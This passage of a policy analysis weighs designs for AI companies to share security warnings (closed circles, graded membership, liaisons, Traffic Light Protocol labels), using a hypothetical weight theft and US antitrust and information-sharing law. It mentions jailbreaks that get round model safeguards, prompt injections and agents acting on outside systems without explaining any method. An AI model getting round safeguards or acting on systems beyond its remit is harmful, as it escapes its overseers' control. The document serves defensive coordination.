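The main weakness is that the company able to stop the harm may be outside the circle. The brief warns more generally that information may not reach the people who most need it if nobody has the job of receiving it. The Forum's planned pilot with non-members might help other frontier developers, but probably not platforms.

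In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director advised a House subcommittee to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because trusted relationships work faster. That is probably true for the Forum's six members, but Mistral and Hugging Face are not part of its channel. Meserole also warned about the open release of models distilled without permission, though he wasn't criticising open weights in general. The Forum might therefore want to know how an open-weight applicant had trained its models.

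### Equal membership

If every member receives every warning, the sender doesn't have to guess who needs it. This arrangement would have suited Hugging Face in July 2026, when it held traces of an attacker but didn't know that OpenAI could identify them.

The nearest working example is the linux-distros list, whose members all do similar work. AI companies differ much more, so on a similar list Hugging Face would receive jailbreaks that it can't fix, and Mistral would learn about competitors' unreleased models. Senders would probably write each warning for the member they trusted least and leave out details that the others could have used.

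The Shared AI Findings Exchange proposed by the Open Secure AI Alliance could become an AI version of this design. Tech.eu reported that Nvidia's Mark Weatherford defended the Linux Foundation's vetting of applicants, saying that members might not want some companies or organisations to join. He gave no criteria in the remarks it published. Asked why OpenAI wasn't a member, he mentioned the queue for approval, which leaves it unclear whether OpenAI had applied.

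A group that builds shared tools can vet applicants fairly lightly, since the tools are meant for wide use. A group that exchanges secrets would also need to check how an applicant stores confidential material and who owns the company. Checking hundreds of applicants this way would take a long time, so the exchange might have to start with a small part of the Alliance.

### Graded membership

In a graded community, members receive different kinds of warning. Mistral might receive test results and reports of prompt injections, while Hugging Face receives reports of malicious uploads and stolen weights. This keeps most secrets among a few companies without shutting anyone out completely. Microsoft's MAPP programme is the closest example, although its tiers depend mostly on members' legal duties and track record.

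Sorting the warnings is difficult because somebody has to do it, perhaps at night and with incomplete information. A sender may misjudge who can help. In July, for example, Hugging Face might have classified the attack against it as an ordinary break-in and told only other platforms. Members may also suspect that a competitor has chosen a narrow category to keep something useful from them. A community would need a rule for doubtful cases, such as sending everyone a short description and letting members ask for more.

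### Separate communities with a liaison

Open-weight developers and platforms could run their own group, and a liaison could pass warnings between it and the Forum. Neither group would have to accept the other's members or views on publication. A company would have to trust only the liaison with its full evidence.

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse does something similar among industry, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies. It handles flaws in ordinary software, so it doesn't show that a liaison could judge a jailbreak or a biological test result. The disagreements between the Linux kernel's security team and linux-distros suggest that two groups with different rules can make it difficult to report a flaw.

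A liaison has to relay each warning, which takes time and may lose detail. A suitable liaison would also be hard to find. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the Forum and the Alliance, but they compete with many of the companies they would be warning. The British and American government institutes have the expertise, but companies would want to know when a government could publish what they sent. Meserole asked Congress to clarify that point.

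### Tools for controlling a warning

Security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard that FIRST maintains, to mark how far recipients may share confidential messages. The current version has four colours, plus a stricter form of amber.

| Label | Who may see the message | Possible use in an AI warning |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The name of an employee suspected of theft |
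| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Fingerprints of stolen weights |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | An attack on agents that a provider's customers run |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A test for a jailbreak that most developers have blocked |
| CLEAR | Anyone | An advisory with a correction |

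The strictest label, RED, can keep a warning from people who need it to act. If Hugging Face's contact received the fingerprints of stolen weights under RED, they couldn't show them to the engineer who runs the upload scanner. Plain AMBER would be too loose, because it allows sharing with clients, and a large cloud company's clients include many AI developers. The labels control only who sees a message, so a graded community would also need rules on what recipients may do with it, like those in the Forum's agreement.

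Named contacts would make the labels easier to enforce. Each company could nominate two or three people, so that a warning to Hugging Face wouldn't automatically go to Nvidia if the purchase goes through. The community would have to replace contacts who leave and make sure that a contact is always on call. It would also need to define "organisation", because AMBER+STRICT might otherwise seem to allow sharing with a parent company.

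A duty to contribute addresses the problem of members that only listen. Enforcing this duty with a quota would be a poor choice, since members could fill the quota with trivial reports, and Meserole advises channels to prioritize useful information over volume. It would be better to count other kinds of useful work. Hugging Face could report how quickly altered copies of a new model spread, and Mistral could test whether a reported jailbreak works on its models and share the result with whoever reported it.

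An existing member could sponsor an applicant, as on linux-distros. This gives other members someone to ask if problems arise, but companies might mainly sponsor their business partners. Allowing independent researchers or government institutes to sponsor applicants would help companies without ties to Forum members.

Expulsion is the final penalty, but it is useful mainly as a threat, because an expelled company keeps what it has learned. A community with graded membership could also punish small mistakes by no longer sending a careless member one type of warning while still sending it others.

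The most useful tool may be a warning that contains only what the recipient must do. An inference provider can install a filter without knowing how a researcher discovered the jailbreak, and a platform can put a hold on a file without knowing what the model inside can do. The recipient then has to trust the sender's judgement, and removing a customer's model on that basis requires a lot of trust.

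A common severity scale would make that easier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a first version, open for public comment until 21 December 2026. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to find. A sender could give Mistral the rating first and the jailbreak's wording later. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, so for now a high score should probably lead to a conversation rather than automatic removal.

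### How GIFCT prepares smaller platforms

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) offers a way to deal with companies that don't yet qualify for membership. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 to keep terrorist material off their services. Members share hashes (digital fingerprints) of known terrorist images and videos, and each member decides what to do when it finds a match.

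Applicants to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) have had to ban terrorist content in their terms of service, be able to receive and act on reports, publish transparency reports and commit publicly to human rights. Many small platforms couldn't meet all these conditions at first, so GIFCT worked with Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported organisation, which mentored them until they could. The membership grew well beyond the four founders.

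An AI warning community could ask Mistral to publish a safety framework, name its contacts and complete a practice exercise with a harmless warning, and could help it with each step. The exercise would show how long Mistral takes to respond, which is better evidence than its public documents. Hugging Face would need different preparation, mainly a private way to receive warnings and a procedure for checking them.

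GIFCT also shows the limits of matching files. After the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the attacker's video. People can also deliberately alter model weights. Civil liberties groups have criticised the hash database because outsiders can't inspect it, and because one company's mistake could lead several platforms to remove the same lawful material. A secret list of banned models would deserve the same criticism, particularly if closed developers wrote it and open-weight developers couldn't appeal.

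### Who could act on which warning?

The table below shows what each type of company could do if the warning is correct and the recipient has the staff to respond.

| Warning | Closed developer | Open-weight developer | Hosting platform | Inference provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way round a closed model's safeguards | Test its own models and block the method | Test and retrain the next release; filter its own service | Very little | Filter requests to models that the method affects |
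| A dangerous capability seen in training | Test its next model; tighten security | Test altered copies; change training data; delay publication | Nothing until someone uploads such a model | Prepare to restrict customers' access |
| Stolen weights | Search its systems for the same attackers | Do the same to protect unpublished weights | Hold matching uploads | Refuse to run matching files |
| A malicious upload | Confirm whether someone is impersonating it; check staff computers | The same, and check its own page for tampering | Remove the upload and search for related ones | Stop loading the file; check its servers |
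| An agent acting on outside systems | Check whether the agent is its own and stop it | Check its own tests; identify the model if possible | Replace exposed passwords; save the traces | Find and suspend the customer running it |

Open-weight developers could use all five warnings, but platforms have almost no use for the first two, which are also the ones that closed developers would least like to spread. Leaving platforms off the lists for those two therefore does little harm.

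The case for sending warnings widely is strongest when agents act on outside systems, because any developer or provider might recognise a server or an account, as OpenAI eventually did in July. A short message listing only those servers and accounts could go to everyone.

### One theft under the four designs

Suppose Google discovers at 09:00 that someone has stolen the weights of an unreleased model. The thief has promised to publish them on Hugging Face at 18:00. Google needs half an hour to prepare a warning, and a liaison would take two more hours to check and rewrite it. These times are invented to show where each design would cause delays.

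| Design | Who knows at 09:30 | When Hugging Face knows | Who can act before 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed circle | The Forum's six members | After publication, unless Google contacts it separately | Members, on their own systems |
| Equal membership | Every member | 09:30 | Every member |
| Graded membership | Named contacts at platforms and providers; developers' security teams | 09:30 | The same people |
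| Separate communities | The Forum's members and the liaison | 11:30, if the liaison is on duty | The Forum's members first, then platforms and providers |

In the closed circle, Amazon and Microsoft could look for the same attackers in their own networks, and Microsoft could watch GitHub, which it owns. Google would surely think of contacting Hugging Face too, but it might have no agreed contact there, and Hugging Face would have to verify that the message came from Google before blocking anything. If Google didn't know where the thief planned to publish, it would have to go through this with every platform.

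With equal membership, a warning would quickly reach Hugging Face, along with many companies that can do little about it. As calculated earlier, if each of 20 members had a 1% chance of leaking the warning, it would leak 18% of the time. A leak could prompt the thief to publish at once. Google's competitors and customers would also learn of the break-in from a leak, so Google's lawyers might hold the warning back while they discussed it, which would make 09:30 an optimistic estimate.

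With graded membership, Google could send two messages. Platforms and inference providers would get the fingerprints and an instruction to hold any match. Closed and open-weight developers would get the attackers' traces, since open-weight developers such as Mistral also have to protect their weights before publishing them. Google wouldn't need to say in either message what the model can do. It could also describe the model's layers, which might help catch a compressed copy that the fingerprints missed, but would reveal something to outsiders about how Google builds its models.

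Hugging Face would still have more than six hours to prepare if the warning went through the liaison. But if Google discovered the theft at 21:00 and the liaison worked office hours, the warning would arrive the next morning, too late to prepare for a thief who published overnight. The liaison role would need to be staffed around the clock for this kind of warning.

Graded membership works best here because Hugging Face gets an early warning and few others do. Google would have to draw up the contact list and negotiate confidentiality beforehand, because it couldn't do both in half an hour. No form of membership can stop a thief from using torrents or a platform outside the community. But many more people would see the weights on Hugging Face, so blocking them there could still slow their spread.

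### What rivals may tell each other

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition laws. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered information such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers, costs or business plans.

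By that standard, a malicious upload, a jailbreak or the address of an attacker's server should be fairly safe to share. A warning about a dangerous capability seen in training is harder to share safely, because it might reveal what a competitor's next model can do and when it will appear. Mondaq places discussions of capabilities and release dates closer to the legal limit. The sender could leave out the date and describe only the test. Each recipient would have to decide for itself whether to delay its model, because an agreement to delay could look like an agreement to restrict output.

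American officials seem willing to tolerate the narrower kind of exchange. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April 2026 that the division watched information-sharing among AI companies but was open to new approaches, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September his successor, Stanley Woodward, said the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance for AI. He offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, but none had asked to meet, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

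The companies disagree about whether they need more antitrust protection. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said everyone should be suspicious of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Senators had tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

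Much of the argument for an antitrust exemption concerns a coordinated slowdown rather than warnings. The argument is much weaker if companies only want to exchange attack traces. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could handle coordination over new capabilities.

Members of a warning community could face private lawsuits even if officials support it. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). A warning community could reduce this risk by keeping records of what members share and having a lawyer review its rules. It could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which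 the department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

European law matters too, since Mistral is French and all these companies sell in Europe. Exchanging commercially sensitive information can be illegal under EU competition rules, even if the companies agree on nothing else. A safety purpose would help justify the exchange, but some details in a warning could still be illegal to send.

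Export controls are a separate problem. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration imposed them on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lifted them in mid-2026. If the administration imposed controls again, an American company might hesitate to send Mistral technical details about a controlled model. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on both export controls and competition law.

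### Whom may rivals exclude?

American courts have long examined groups of competitors that keep others out. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news cooperative whose rules made it hard for members' competitors to join. In 1985 it held that a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member wasn't automatically illegal, but could be if the cooperative had market power or controlled something businesses needed to compete.

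A warning community doesn't have to admit everyone. It could defend refusing a company that had leaked secrets or couldn't act on warnings. Refusing Mistral because its models undercut the members' prices would be much harder to defend. Refusing a company also becomes legally riskier if the warnings become so useful that customers hesitate to buy from a company that doesn't receive them.

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused large AI companies of trying to write the rules among themselves. He was objecting to Amodei's proposed waiver, but an excluded company could say the same about a warning community. Published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and a chance to appeal would help answer that complaint. Graded membership is easier to defend than a flat refusal because the community can explain why a company receives one kind of warning and not another,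 though it also gives companies more decisions to challenge.

### A protection that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives US companies firmer protection than the agencies' guidance does. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the Act exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share cybersecurity information with each other, and protects any trade secrets they share. It also exempts shared information from freedom of information requests and limits what federal agencies may do with it.

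The Act protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". These include software vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control, so the traces that Hugging Face found in July should qualify. A jailbreak for planning cyberattacks is less certain, because it defeats a model's safeguards without necessarily breaking into a computer. A test result about biological weapons probably doesn't qualify. The Act therefore helps least with capability warnings, where competition law is also least clear. It also doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges about future competitive plans, so it wouldn't excuse an unfair exclusion or a shared release schedule.

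Congress has let the Act lapse twice. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026. After a second, shorter gap, Congress extended it to 30 September. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that this extension applied retroactively to the original expiry date. A stopgap funding law then extended the Act into December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Industry groups warned that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections.

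The Act currently expires on 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but a Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul also insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The expiry date still hadn't changed on 23 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

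If the Act lapses again, companies may still share warnings, and the 2014 statement would still indicate how the agencies view such sharing. But companies would lose the statutory exemption, and during the lapse they couldn't be sure that Congress would restore it retroactively.
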